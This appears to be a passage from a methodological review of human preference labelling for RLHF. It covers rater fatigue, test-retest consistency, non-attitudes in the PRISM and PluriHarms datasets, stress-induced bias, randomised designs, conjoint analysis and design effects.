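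This reading holds only if the cases heard late in a session resemble those heard early. In a reply published the same year, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard reported that the late cases were different. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. These prisoners won 15% of their cases, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. If every prisoner heard early had a lawyer and every prisoner heard late did not, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15% even if the judges never tired.

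That false fatigue effect is large, but much smaller than the reported fall. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline persisted when they accounted for legal representation. In 2016 Glöckner proposed another mechanism that needs no fatigue. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average, compared with five for refusals. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will fill the last slots with short cases, which are mostly refusals. Glöckner's simulations of this mechanism produced part of the decline, which led Glöckner to conclude that the original study had overestimated the effect.

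Raters who can skip or postpone tasks may leave long conversations until after lunch. The last pairs before lunch will then be short and simple, and any change in the raters' choices may be due to the pairs rather than to fatigue.

### Labels over the course of a project

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded the time of every label in a project lasting about ten weeks. Three students, all native Setswana speakers, labelled the sentiment of 3,565 Setswana tweets. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500, each at their own pace.

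Agreement between the three raters fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over the same period, the average run of identical labels lengthened from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. This increase was consistent for two raters and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret longer runs as a sign of working on autopilot.

A change in the mix of tweets can also lengthen runs. In the finished dataset, 43% of tweets are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. A careful rater who saw them in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6 tweets. If a batch were 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average would rise to 1.85 even if the rater stayed just as careful. But all three raters labelled the same tweets, so a change in the mix should have lengthened everyone's runs. The weaker trend for one rater suggests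 that the other two did change how they labelled.

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three raters labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a context, and they note that the later batches overlapped with deadlines and exam preparation. But people who label a tweet within the same minute may also be sitting together, which could raise agreement because they influence each other's labels. Early batches had short gaps and late ones had long gaps, so the effect of the gap is hard to separate from that of fatigue.

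Speed and difficulty explained little of the drop in agreement. The raters went from about 20 seconds per label to under 9, but most of that speedup came before agreement fell sharply. Agreement was about the same for long and short tweets.

None of this concerned preferences, and agreement between raters is only indirect evidence about any one of them. Raters who all became stricter together would still agree, and careful raters could disagree because they had drifted apart. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, followed a single expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function, then repeated the work months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. Both times, the labels went through much the same functions, but they began one step apart. Averaging more labels from the same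 occasion would not have removed this shift.

Evidence on how position within a session affects preference labels is very limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) names fatigue and question order as threats to reliable choices but doesn't measure their effects. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked the quality of preference labels over long sessions and found that it declined less with its own labelling method than with a plain choice between two responses. Each method had a separate group of five raters, so the difference could be due to the raters. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, designed a system that assigns tasks according to raters' mood and fatigue, but tested it on simulated raters whose performance fell by an assumed 2% or 4%.

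Some researchers take precautions against fatigue and drift. In *SIPO* (2025), a study of image generators, human judges compared 200 pairs in an order randomised separately for each group, and could take breaks when they wanted. The researchers excluded judges who chose the same side almost every time. When the sides are random, such judges add noise but don't favour either model.

### Asking the same person twice

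A more direct way to study unstable judgments is to give raters the same item again after a delay, which researchers call a test–retest. This is rare, and the usual check on quality is agreement between different raters. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported test–retest consistency. Very few of the practitioners interviewed for the 2026 study had measured it, although one called it "low-hanging fruit".

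*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one of the few tests of whether preference labels stay the same over time. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Same response preferred again | Rate |
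|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

A change from a preference to "about the same" also counts as a failure to repeat, so not all of the other 24 were reversals. The difference between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction, but with so few judgments it could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model only on pairs with strong preferences.

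A rate of 68% may sound as though people barely have preferences, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts rates like this. If a person picks a response with probability $p$ each time, they make the same choice twice with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

At $p = 0.8$, this is 68%. Ignoring ties, people with a clear preference but noisy choices, who favour one response four times out of five, would therefore produce this result. The rate also can't distinguish random changes from a consistent shift in judgment. Ten people who had all become less tolerant of personal details over the three days could produce the same 68% as ten who had wavered at random.

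The stability of raters' judgments depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters who scored the similarity of paired responses saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. Their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. Raters probably change their minds less about whether two texts are similar than about which one is better.

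Repeating items requires extra labels and may also change how raters judge. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites a warning by the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff that repetition can make raters careless and lead them to relax their standards when they are tired. A retest at the end of a long session may therefore measure boredom caused partly by the retest itself.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

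Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that many responses collected for RLHF don't reflect genuine preferences. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Such answers are known as non-attitudes. They argue that if a rater has no view about a response, no method of combining labels can recover one.

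Their evidence comes from two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, participants rated answers to their own prompts. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. These people therefore all saw the same items, but they rated prompts rather than AI responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of items with very similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Their main results look contradictory for PRISM:

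| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 | 240 of 673 |
| Pooled rate | 19.9% | 35.7% |
| Median rate per rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The pooled rate of 19.9% and the median of 56.4% more likely come from different sets of pairs than from the same set. They could describe the same data if a few very consistent raters supplied most of the pairs, because the pooled rate gives each pair equal weight while the median gives each rater equal weight. But in a robustness check, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% are inconsistent, close to the median.

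The PluriHarms figures support the same conclusion. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, so a rater with all seven pairs could have a rate of 28.6% (two in seven) or 42.9% (three in seven), but not 36.7%. At a looser threshold, each rater had 30 pairs, and 11 in 30 is 36.7%.

If the PRISM median comes from the larger set, it is weak evidence of unstable preferences. The search matched only prompts, and PRISM showed up to four different answers to each opening prompt. Four answers make six pairs, so the 8,011 conversations could supply up to about 48,000 pairs in which someone rated different answers to the same question. Participants who scored a good answer 30 points above a bad one were doing what the study asked. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses.

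Requiring the same model as well left 44 pairs, which are better evidence of instability. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, averaging 35. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, because they could think of no reasonable preference that would explain the difference. They classified another 14 as preferences that people constructed on the spot, four as signs of confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled view.

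Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 pairs for being inconsistent, so the pairs show that large inconsistencies occur but not how often. Calculating a rate would also require the number of identical items that people scored consistently. Three scores for one greeting can make three pairs, so there may be fewer than 44 separate items. The paired items had the same prompt, response and model, but the rest of the conversation and the other answers on the screen could differ. A person might reasonably score a plain greeting 100 beside three worse answers and 50 beside three better ones, though such differences hardly explain a score of 10.

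In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the seven pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. A rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. In each of the other four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful, but raters scored it at least 15 points lower than the other prompt in 7.9% of cases.

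Some of the apparent inconsistency may come from a real difference between the prompts that raters agree on. On average, raters scored one reactor prompt 79.6 and the other 64.7. If most people find "ignoring alarms" more worrying than "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms", they may be responding consistently to texts that the researchers considered equivalent. Wording that changes everyone's judgment in the same way can bias a dataset, but it doesn't mean that raters have no opinion.

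### Whether inconsistent raters are more permissive

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent raters judged content to be less harmful, with a correlation of –0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score. They conclude that inconsistency is tied to a more permissive standard and is not symmetrical noise.

This analysis uses a different measure of inconsistency. It groups the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm, and calculates for each rater

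$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of the rater's scores}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do in general. But the prompts in a theme are different requests, and Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful they were. A rater who notices the differences will have a higher ratio than one who gives everything in the theme the same score.

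The limits of the scale could produce a negative correlation even if every rater's judgments were stable. Suppose ten prompts have harmfulness 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and the five most harmful form a theme. One rater scores them exactly. A strict rater adds 40 points to every score and a lenient one subtracts 40, except that scores can't go above 100 or below 0.

| | Strict | Exact | Lenient |
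|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within the theme | all 100 | 60 to 100 | 20 to 60 |
| Average of all ten scores | 85 | 55 | 21 |
| Variance within the theme | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Variance of all ten scores | 361 | 917 | 521 |
| Inconsistency ratio | 0 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

The strict rater looks perfectly consistent because the top of the scale hides the differences between harmful prompts. Dividing by the rater's overall variance doesn't fix this, since their scores for milder prompts still vary. A theme of mild prompts would have the opposite effect, because the lenient rater's scores would cluster at 0. The PluriHarms themes are mostly types of harm, so a ceiling effect is plausible, but finding out how much of the –0.65 it explains would require reanalysing the individual scores.

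Ghafouri and colleagues then tested what happens when a developer keeps only the more consistent half of the raters. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, while drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11.

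Li and colleagues report that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but 17 of 150 is only 11.3%. Adding the 11 from the inconsistent half gives 18.7%, so the reported figure may combine both halves, or it may rest on fewer than 150 prompts. They also chose the prompts to include many borderline cases, where a small change in the pool of raters can easily reverse a majority. Keeping a random half of the raters would also flip some verdicts, and that number is the right baseline for the 17.

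The other headline figure, a shift of more than 13 points in the average rating, is the difference between the two halves. The consistent half scored prompts 13.19 points higher than the inconsistent half, so dropping the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

### What a consistency filter removes

Whatever causes the correlation, a developer who drops inconsistent raters from PluriHarms also drops many of the more permissive ones, so the remaining labels come from a stricter group. This shift would be hard to notice from demographic records, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that background and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in inconsistency. The filtered pool could have the same mix of ages, genders and politics as before.

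Background still affects the harm scores themselves. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated raters tended to give lower scores, although all the traits they measured explained only 2.3% of the variance. A filter that favours high scores could therefore slightly reduce these groups' influence, but the larger change would be within each group.

The same thing can happen with preference labels, where a filter on repeated choices favours raters with strong tastes. Suppose that no rater is careless, and that 30% of raters choose the detailed response 90% of the time while the other 70% choose it 30% of the time. The detailed response wins 48% of comparisons. By the formula above, raters in the first group repeat their choice on 82% of pairs and raters in the second on 58%. If the developer keeps only raters who repeat at least 15 of 20 choices, 86% of the first group pass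 but only 9% of the second. Among the remaining raters, the detailed response wins 78% of comparisons.

Filtering makes sense for raters who click at random, since their labels contain no information about the responses. But repeated choices alone can't distinguish such a rater from an attentive one who finds the two responses about equally good. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, which fits both weak preferences and non-attitudes. They also warn that consistency doesn't guarantee validity. For example, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every retest while answering a different question from the one the developer asked. They leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves a reward model.

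### Stress shared by many raters

If raters tire or waver independently, the changes in their judgments may partly cancel out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could instead shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. Raters who spend weeks reading about abuse or self-harm, for low pay and with little support, might come to prefer responses that comfort and validate the user.

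Let $p_0$ be the probability that raters in their normal state prefer response $y$ to $y'$ on prompt $x$. Stress changes this probability by $\delta(x)$, and a share $f$ of the labels come from raters under stress. The win rate in the data is then

$$\bar p = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,\big(p_0 + \delta(x)\big) = p_0 + f\,\delta(x).$$

If 20% of labels come from stressed raters and stress adds 15 points to the comforting response's win rate among them, its overall win rate rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. This would raise the score gap in a Bradley–Terry reward model by 0.12. In the idealised version of reinforcement learning described for sycophancy, with $\beta = 3$, the odds of producing the comforting response would rise by about 43%.

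More labels don't remove this shift, because its average isn't zero. It can occur even when raters don't influence one another and aren't stressed at the same moment. Correlation between raters has a separate effect, on the precision of the estimate. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent raters, so a developer who treated all 1,000 as independent would be far too confident in the win rate.

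If $f$ and $\delta$ are the same for every prompt, the data accurately describe a partly stressed workforce, but the developer wanted the views of people in a normal state. Stress becomes a confounder when it is also linked to what raters see. Suppose raters are stressed for 40% of labels on crisis prompts and 5% of labels on everyday prompts. With $\delta = 0.15$ on both, stress raises the win rate of comforting responses by 6 points on crisis prompts and by less than 1 point on everyday ones. A reward model would learn that users in a crisis want more comfort than other users, partly because the raters were stressed.

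Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation rises steadily with their cumulative exposure to distressing content.
- Models trained on affected labels show the validating style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters, under different working conditions, differ most on emotional prompts.
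- On prompts about distress, affected models offer much more validation relative to practical advice or referrals.
- On borderline safety prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to engage supportively instead of giving a formulaic refusal.

Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that data vendors and developers keep private. The other four are about models, whose style may also come from deliberate design, system prompts or other training data. A developer who wanted a warmer assistant for people in distress could produce the same pattern.

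Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no test on rater data. They cite evidence of psychological strain mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and acknowledge that direct evidence about people who rank AI responses is limited. Their planned pilot would compare three stages of an open model, Tulu 3, to check whether their measures of emotional style work. The pilot can't test the effect of stress on raters, because the new preference labels for that model came from GPT-4o.

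Even with a vendor's records, the first prediction would be hard to test by observation alone. Raters with the most exposure also have the most practice, and they may have judged later batches, newer models and a different mix of prompts. A growing preference for comforting responses could result from the order in which the work was done, as some of the decline in favorable parole rulings probably did.

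## Randomising who judges what, in which order and under which instructions

If a clerk had randomised the order of the Israeli parole cases, prisoners without lawyers would not have been concentrated at the end of each session, and a decline in favourable rulings would have been much better evidence that the judges were tired. Developers collecting preference data can randomise the order of work too, as well as which annotators judge which items and which instructions they follow.

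Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, explain why random assignment helps. People who use hate speech are more likely to read hateful texts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on their ratings may learn that some hateful texts are good. If a platform assigns texts at random, readers' characteristics don't affect what they read. The platform also knows how likely each text was to be assigned, which an analyst of non-randomised data can only estimate. Lin and colleagues treat crowdsourced datasets in general as randomised experiments. That is too broad for preference data, since the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF wrote their own prompts.

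### What each draw removes

Assigning prompts to raters at random breaks the link between raters' interests, knowledge or beliefs and the questions they judge. In the example of experts and lay raters, the detailed answer would win 60% of comparisons on both technical and everyday prompts, instead of 76% on technical prompts and 44% on everyday ones. The randomisation has to cover the whole pool of raters. If a vendor assigns medical prompts at random among doctors and all other prompts at random among everyone else, any comparison between medical and other prompts is still confounded.

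Raters given the same prompts may still see different responses, for instance if the developer updated the model after some of them had quit. One remedy is to draw the responses to each prompt at random from a fixed set of models. PRISM did this for opening turns, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* picked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 at random for each query. Later turns are harder to randomise because a conversation normally continues from the response the rater liked. A developer could continue from a randomly chosen response instead, but raters would then often have to continue from one they had just rejected.

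Randomising which side each response appears on stops a rater's side bias from favouring any particular feature or model. The bias remains, but only as noise. With a side bias of 0.4, a response that would otherwise win 70% of the time wins 69%. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which had students compare AI answers with answers from a real discussion platform, randomised the sides separately for every pair.

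Partial randomisation can leave some of the bias in place. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally test language models, randomised the order for half of its assignments. If the other half always showed the same model on the left, a side bias of 0.4 would give that model 60% of the choices against an equally good rival in that half, and 55% overall.

Randomising the order of tasks breaks the link between how long a rater has been working and the type of task. The rater who picked the longer response 65% of the time when fresh and 45% when tired would pick it 55% of the time on both everyday and coding prompts. That figure still averages fresh and tired judgments, so a developer who wants only fresh ones also needs shorter sessions. Each rater needs a separately shuffled list, because if everyone shares one, they all reach the same last pair tired. Shuffling within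 a weekly batch doesn't address differences between batches unless the developer carries some older pairs over into later weeks.

Instructions are the hardest to randomise. If a developer randomly assigns raters to seek help or to provoke harm, the two groups will contain similar people. But if the raters still write their own prompts, the instruction changes both the prompts and the standard for judging responses, so a difference in labels could come from either. To separate the two effects, the developer has to collect the prompts first, then randomly choose which standard each rater applies to each prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated the benefit using artificial labels for HH-RLHF's responses under both standards. When each standard occurred only with its own type of prompt in training, reward models correctly predicted just under 55% of choices where a standard was applied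 to the other type of prompt, barely better than guessing. Accuracy on those choices rose as the link between standard and prompt type in the training data weakened.

### What random assignment leaves in place

Random assignment doesn't remove differences in taste or make the raters representative. The 60% figure comes from a pool in which experts make half of all judgments. In a pool with 10% experts, the same randomisation would give 44%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore describe the gold standard as random allocation across a *representative* population, which makes recruiting the right raters a separate requirement from assigning them at random.

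Raters can also undo the randomisation by skipping tasks. Suppose a developer assigns long pairs at random to equal numbers of experts and lay raters, but experts complete 90% of theirs and lay raters only 50%. The detailed answer then wins 66% of the completed comparisons, instead of the 60% it would win if everyone finished. Quality filters can have the same effect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Checking whether such losses matter requires a record of what each rater was assigned, as well as what they completed.

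### Randomising one feature of a response

Randomly assigning whole responses can show that raters prefer one model's answers to another's, but not why, because the answers may differ in length, tone and accuracy at once. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) addressed the same problem in political surveys. In one earlier experiment, researchers changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together in a news story, so nobody could tell which of these had swayed readers.

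Their solution, the conjoint experiment, came from market research. People choose between two invented profiles whose attributes a computer has drawn at random. Hainmueller and colleagues asked Americans five times which of two immigrants they would admit, varying nine attributes at once, including education, profession and country of origin. Because the random draw makes each attribute unrelated to the others, the researchers can estimate the effect of each from the same choices.

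They call this effect the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For a change in attribute $j$ from level $\ell_0$ to level $\ell$, it is

$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_{a_{-j}} \pi(a_{-j})\,\big[\bar Y(\ell, a_{-j}) - \bar Y(\ell_0, a_{-j})\big].$$

Here $a_{-j}$ is the profile's other attributes, $\pi$ is how often each combination of them occurs, and $\bar Y$ is the probability that people choose the profile. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) makes explicit that $\bar Y$ is already an average over respondents and opposing profiles. An AMCE of zero can therefore mean that nobody cares about the attribute, or that half the raters like it as much as the other half dislike it.

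Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt the measure to pairs of AI responses that differ only in whether they have the feature. Their version is the probability of choosing the response with the feature, so 50% means the feature has no effect on average.

The weights $\pi$ matter whenever the effect of one feature depends on another. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% of the political-science studies they reviewed gave every level of an attribute the same chance of appearing. They reanalysed one such study of congressional candidates, in which being a woman had lowered a candidate's chances by only 0.09 percentage points. When they weighted the profiles to resemble real members of Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones.

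*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found a similar pattern when it compared answers with and without personal memories. Under ordinary instructions to the model, the answer with memories won 38.7% of comparisons and lost 41.9%, with the rest tied. But it was ahead by 9 points for GPT-5.2 and by 12 for Claude Opus 5, and behind by 29 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without Gemini, the small average loss would have been a lead of about 10 points. These gaps are imprecise, since the study spread 821 judgments over three models and three styles of instruction. The study also kept only the 15 of each person's 100 queries on which memory changed the answer most, so its averages describe only those queries.

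It is also harder to change a single feature in text than in an invented profile. A computer can change a candidate's age from 52 to 60 and leave the rest of the profile alone, but if a developer asks a language model to make an answer warmer, the new version may also be longer and less direct. Raters who like length will then appear to like warmth. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of completeness and conciseness, which rarely occur together because a complete answer usually needs elaboration. They recommend generating pairs that differ in a single feature, but this requires finer control over a model's writing than a simple request provides.

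The memory experiment has the same limit. The researchers controlled whether the model received a user's memories, so they could cleanly estimate the effect of that access, but they couldn't estimate what raters think of personal details as cleanly because the answers also differed in length, format and general quality.

A developer can measure the other features after each rewrite and discard pairs in which they changed too much. The remaining pairs may then come mostly from prompts where the feature is easy to change. Hainmueller and colleagues accepted a similar restriction when they excluded implausible profiles, such as doctors without a college education. Using existing texts avoids the rewriting, but the features are not assigned at random. *MoCa* (2023) estimated AMCEs from moral and causal stories written for earlier experiments, and acknowledges that the choice of stories may have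 biased the results.

### Designs that make rater effects measurable

Random assignment keeps differences between raters from biasing a comparison. Measuring those differences takes some planning about which raters judge which pairs.

An analyst can estimate a rater's slopes when that person judges many pairs. If several raters judge the same pair, the analyst can also tell whether an unexpected choice reflects an unusual pair or an unusual rater. According to Zhang and colleagues, HH-RLHF and PRISM had only one rater per prompt, so they don't allow this second comparison, but part of Community Alignment does. The preference labels in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 required three to five independent raters per item (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025).

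A fully crossed design, in which everyone judges everything, separates rater effects from pair effects most clearly, but 100 raters and 1,000 pairs would need 100,000 labels. Linked blocks need only 20,000. With the pairs in ten blocks of 100 and the raters in ten groups of ten, the first group judges blocks 1 and 2, the second judges blocks 2 and 3, and so on until the tenth judges blocks 10 and 1, so 20 people judge each pair. If detailed answers win more often in block 2 than in block 1, the first group's choices help to establish whether the pairs or the raters differ, because the same ten people judged both blocks. Without shared blocks, any difference between two groups could come from the raters or the pairs.

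*From Feelings to Metrics* applied this idea on a very small scale. Each of six raters judged ten regular items, balanced so that everyone saw both pairs of models and both types of prompt, plus two items that all six shared. Two shared items are enough to identify a rater who has misunderstood the task, but far too few to estimate any rater's taste.

Repeated items separate lasting differences between raters from wavering. Suppose rater $i$ picks the left response in a given pair with probability $p_i$ each time. The formula for repeated choices, $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, gives the rater's agreement with their own earlier judgment when $p = p_i$, and the agreement between two random raters when $p$ is the average over all raters. Averaged over raters, the difference is

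$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

If raters repeat their own choice 68% of the time but agree with one another 60% of the time, their probabilities of choosing a given response have a variance of 0.04, or a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If both rates were 68%, the raters would all have the same probability, and every disagreement would be noise. The calculation assumes that raters don't remember their first answer and that their judgements don't drift before the second. The risk that they remember is a reason to wait before repeating a pair and to swap the sides on which the responses appear.

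### Why more labels do not replace more raters

Two labels from the same rater tend to resemble each other because the same taste is behind both. The intra-rater correlation, $\rho$, measures this resemblance. If every rater gives $m$ labels, the variance of an overall win rate is larger than it would be with independent labels by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.05 = 3.45$, so 5,000 labels carry about as much information as 1,450 independent ones. A correlation of 0.05 arises if raters' rates of choosing the detailed answer vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

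| Raters | Labels per rater | Total labels | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 1,450 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,680 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 2,900 |

Doubling the number of labels from each rater adds about 16% to the information, while doubling the number of raters adds 100%. With this correlation, 100 raters could never provide more information than $100/0.05 = 2{,}000$ independent labels, however many labels each one gave.

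The same calculation ranks the public datasets differently from their raw comparison counts. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters in HH-RLHF and 27,172 from 1,500 raters in PRISM. If the correlation were 0.05 in both, and raters within each dataset had judged equally many comparisons, HH-RLHF would be equivalent to about 2,300 independent comparisons and PRISM to about 14,600. Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters, would be equivalent to about 55,700. The true figures are probably lower because unequal workloads increase the design effect. The correlation also surely differs between features and datasets.

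This arithmetic applies to averages meant to hold for people outside the pool. If the goal is to learn one rater's tastes, more labels from that rater are what is needed. Comparisons within raters are also less affected. For example, when everyone judges both technical and everyday prompts, each person's general liking for detail largely cancels out of the difference between the two.

Methods for choosing which prompts to label can overlook differences between raters. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) calculate how often to ask each question so that a limited number of answers yields the most accurate ranking. Their model assumes that everyone shares the same preferences and that the noise in each answer is independent, so 1,000 answers from one person are as informative as 1,000 answers from 1,000 people. Because real raters differ,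 a developer would also have to decide whom to ask.

### Judging one's own prompts and other people's

Unlike these designs, a two-by-two design can establish whether people judge answers to their own prompts differently. Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, each write a set of prompts and then judge the answers to both sets. The invented figures below are the share of comparisons in which the rater chooses the response that agrees with the user.

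| | Ana's prompts | Ben's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana judges | 73% | 60% |
| Ben judges | 55% | 58% |

Ana's row averages 66.5% and Ben's 56.5%, so Ana likes agreement 10 points more than Ben does. Ana's prompts average 64% and Ben's 59%, so agreement does 5 points better on Ana's prompts. The two cells in which people judge their own prompts average 65.5%, against 57.5% for the other two, so authorship adds 8 points.

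When annotators judge only prompts they wrote themselves, the data contain only the 73% and the 58%. The 15-point gap combines the difference in taste with the difference in prompts, and the effect of authorship can't be seen because it raises both figures. Adding only one of the missing cells doesn't separate these effects. If Ana judges Ben's prompts, the drop from 73% to 60% could come from authorship or from the prompts. If Ben judges Ana's, the drop from 73% to 55% could come from authorship or from taste. A real study would use many people in both roles, hide the authors' names and mix the prompts in random order.

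Prompt authors know what they meant, have a stake in the answer and usually hold the beliefs in the prompt. Testing the conjecture about sycophancy would therefore also require a group of strangers who share the author's belief, to separate the effect of belief from the other two factors. If these strangers favour agreement as much as the author does, the belief is enough to explain the effect.

Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, used this kind of design for web search. Paid raters contributed 23,530 queries from their own Google histories. In six experiments, raters chose between two sets of ten search results, placed on the left or right at random. Each query went to its owner and to five randomly chosen raters from the same pool, and nothing on the screen showed whose it was. In five of the experiments, the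 researchers had deliberately made one set worse, for example by swapping high-ranked results with lower ones.

Owners picked the better set more reliably than strangers in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in three. On a scale from –1 (always the worse set) to 1 (always the better), owners scored 0.003 to 0.049 higher. These gains were small, but so were some of the differences in quality between the sets. Detecting the better set took 0% to 44% fewer raters when the raters were owners. The sixth experiment tested a real proposed change to Google's search. Strangers judged the change fairly negatively, while owners were close to neutral, and the owners' judgements matched the behaviour of live users better.

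Owners' memory could explain part of their advantage. In two of the three experiments with significant gains, the better set was Google's actual top ten, which owners might have recognised from their original search. In the third, both sets differed from what Google would have shown, but owners still needed 21% fewer raters. Because participation was incomplete, Chouldechova and Mease could use only the queries that both the owner and at least one stranger had judged, which made up 39–55% of the queries in each experiment.

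These experiments measured how well people recognised better results. They can't show whether people who write prompts favour flattery or agreement, since in that case no set of answers is better by construction.

Studies of AI responses that fully separate the effect of authorship from differences between raters are hard to find, though some compare people's ratings of their own conversations or creations with outsiders' ratings. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), 34 people rated their own conversations with a chatbot, and outsiders rated some of the same conversations as if they had been the user. In *Roleplay-doh* (2024), counselling experts built AI patients for training, with or without a set of principles they had written. The creators saw a larger improvement from the principles than other counsellors did. The outsiders often noticed the same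 behaviour but valued it differently. One thought that a patient built with the principles sounded robotic, while its creator thought it talked like a real person. In both studies the outsiders were a separate group, so differences between the groups, as well as authorship, could account for the gap in ratings.

### Natural prompts and people who care about the answer

The main objection to assigned prompts is that raters may lack the knowledge or the stake to judge the responses well, and the search experiments support it. Someone who has never programmed can't easily tell which of two fixes for a bug will work. Chouldechova and Mease cite an earlier study in which general raters gave too much weight to matching keywords when they judged results for programming and biomedical queries. They also expected strangers' judgments to become less useful as search became more personal, perhaps "completely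 useless for many experiments". This problem is worse for a chatbot that remembers its users. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* also supports the objection, since it found that outsiders agreed poorly with a post's writer about the emotions in it.

Prompts can be assigned at random without being artificial, since a prompt from a real user can still go to a randomly chosen rater. The general and scientific prompts in *HelpSteer3-Preference* came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and the coding and multilingual ones came from a similar collection, ShareGPT. Prompts that raters write for a study aren't necessarily natural. The queries that raters gave Chouldechova and Mease contained about half as many spelling errors as a random sample of Google searches, perhaps because the raters picked out the corrected versions.

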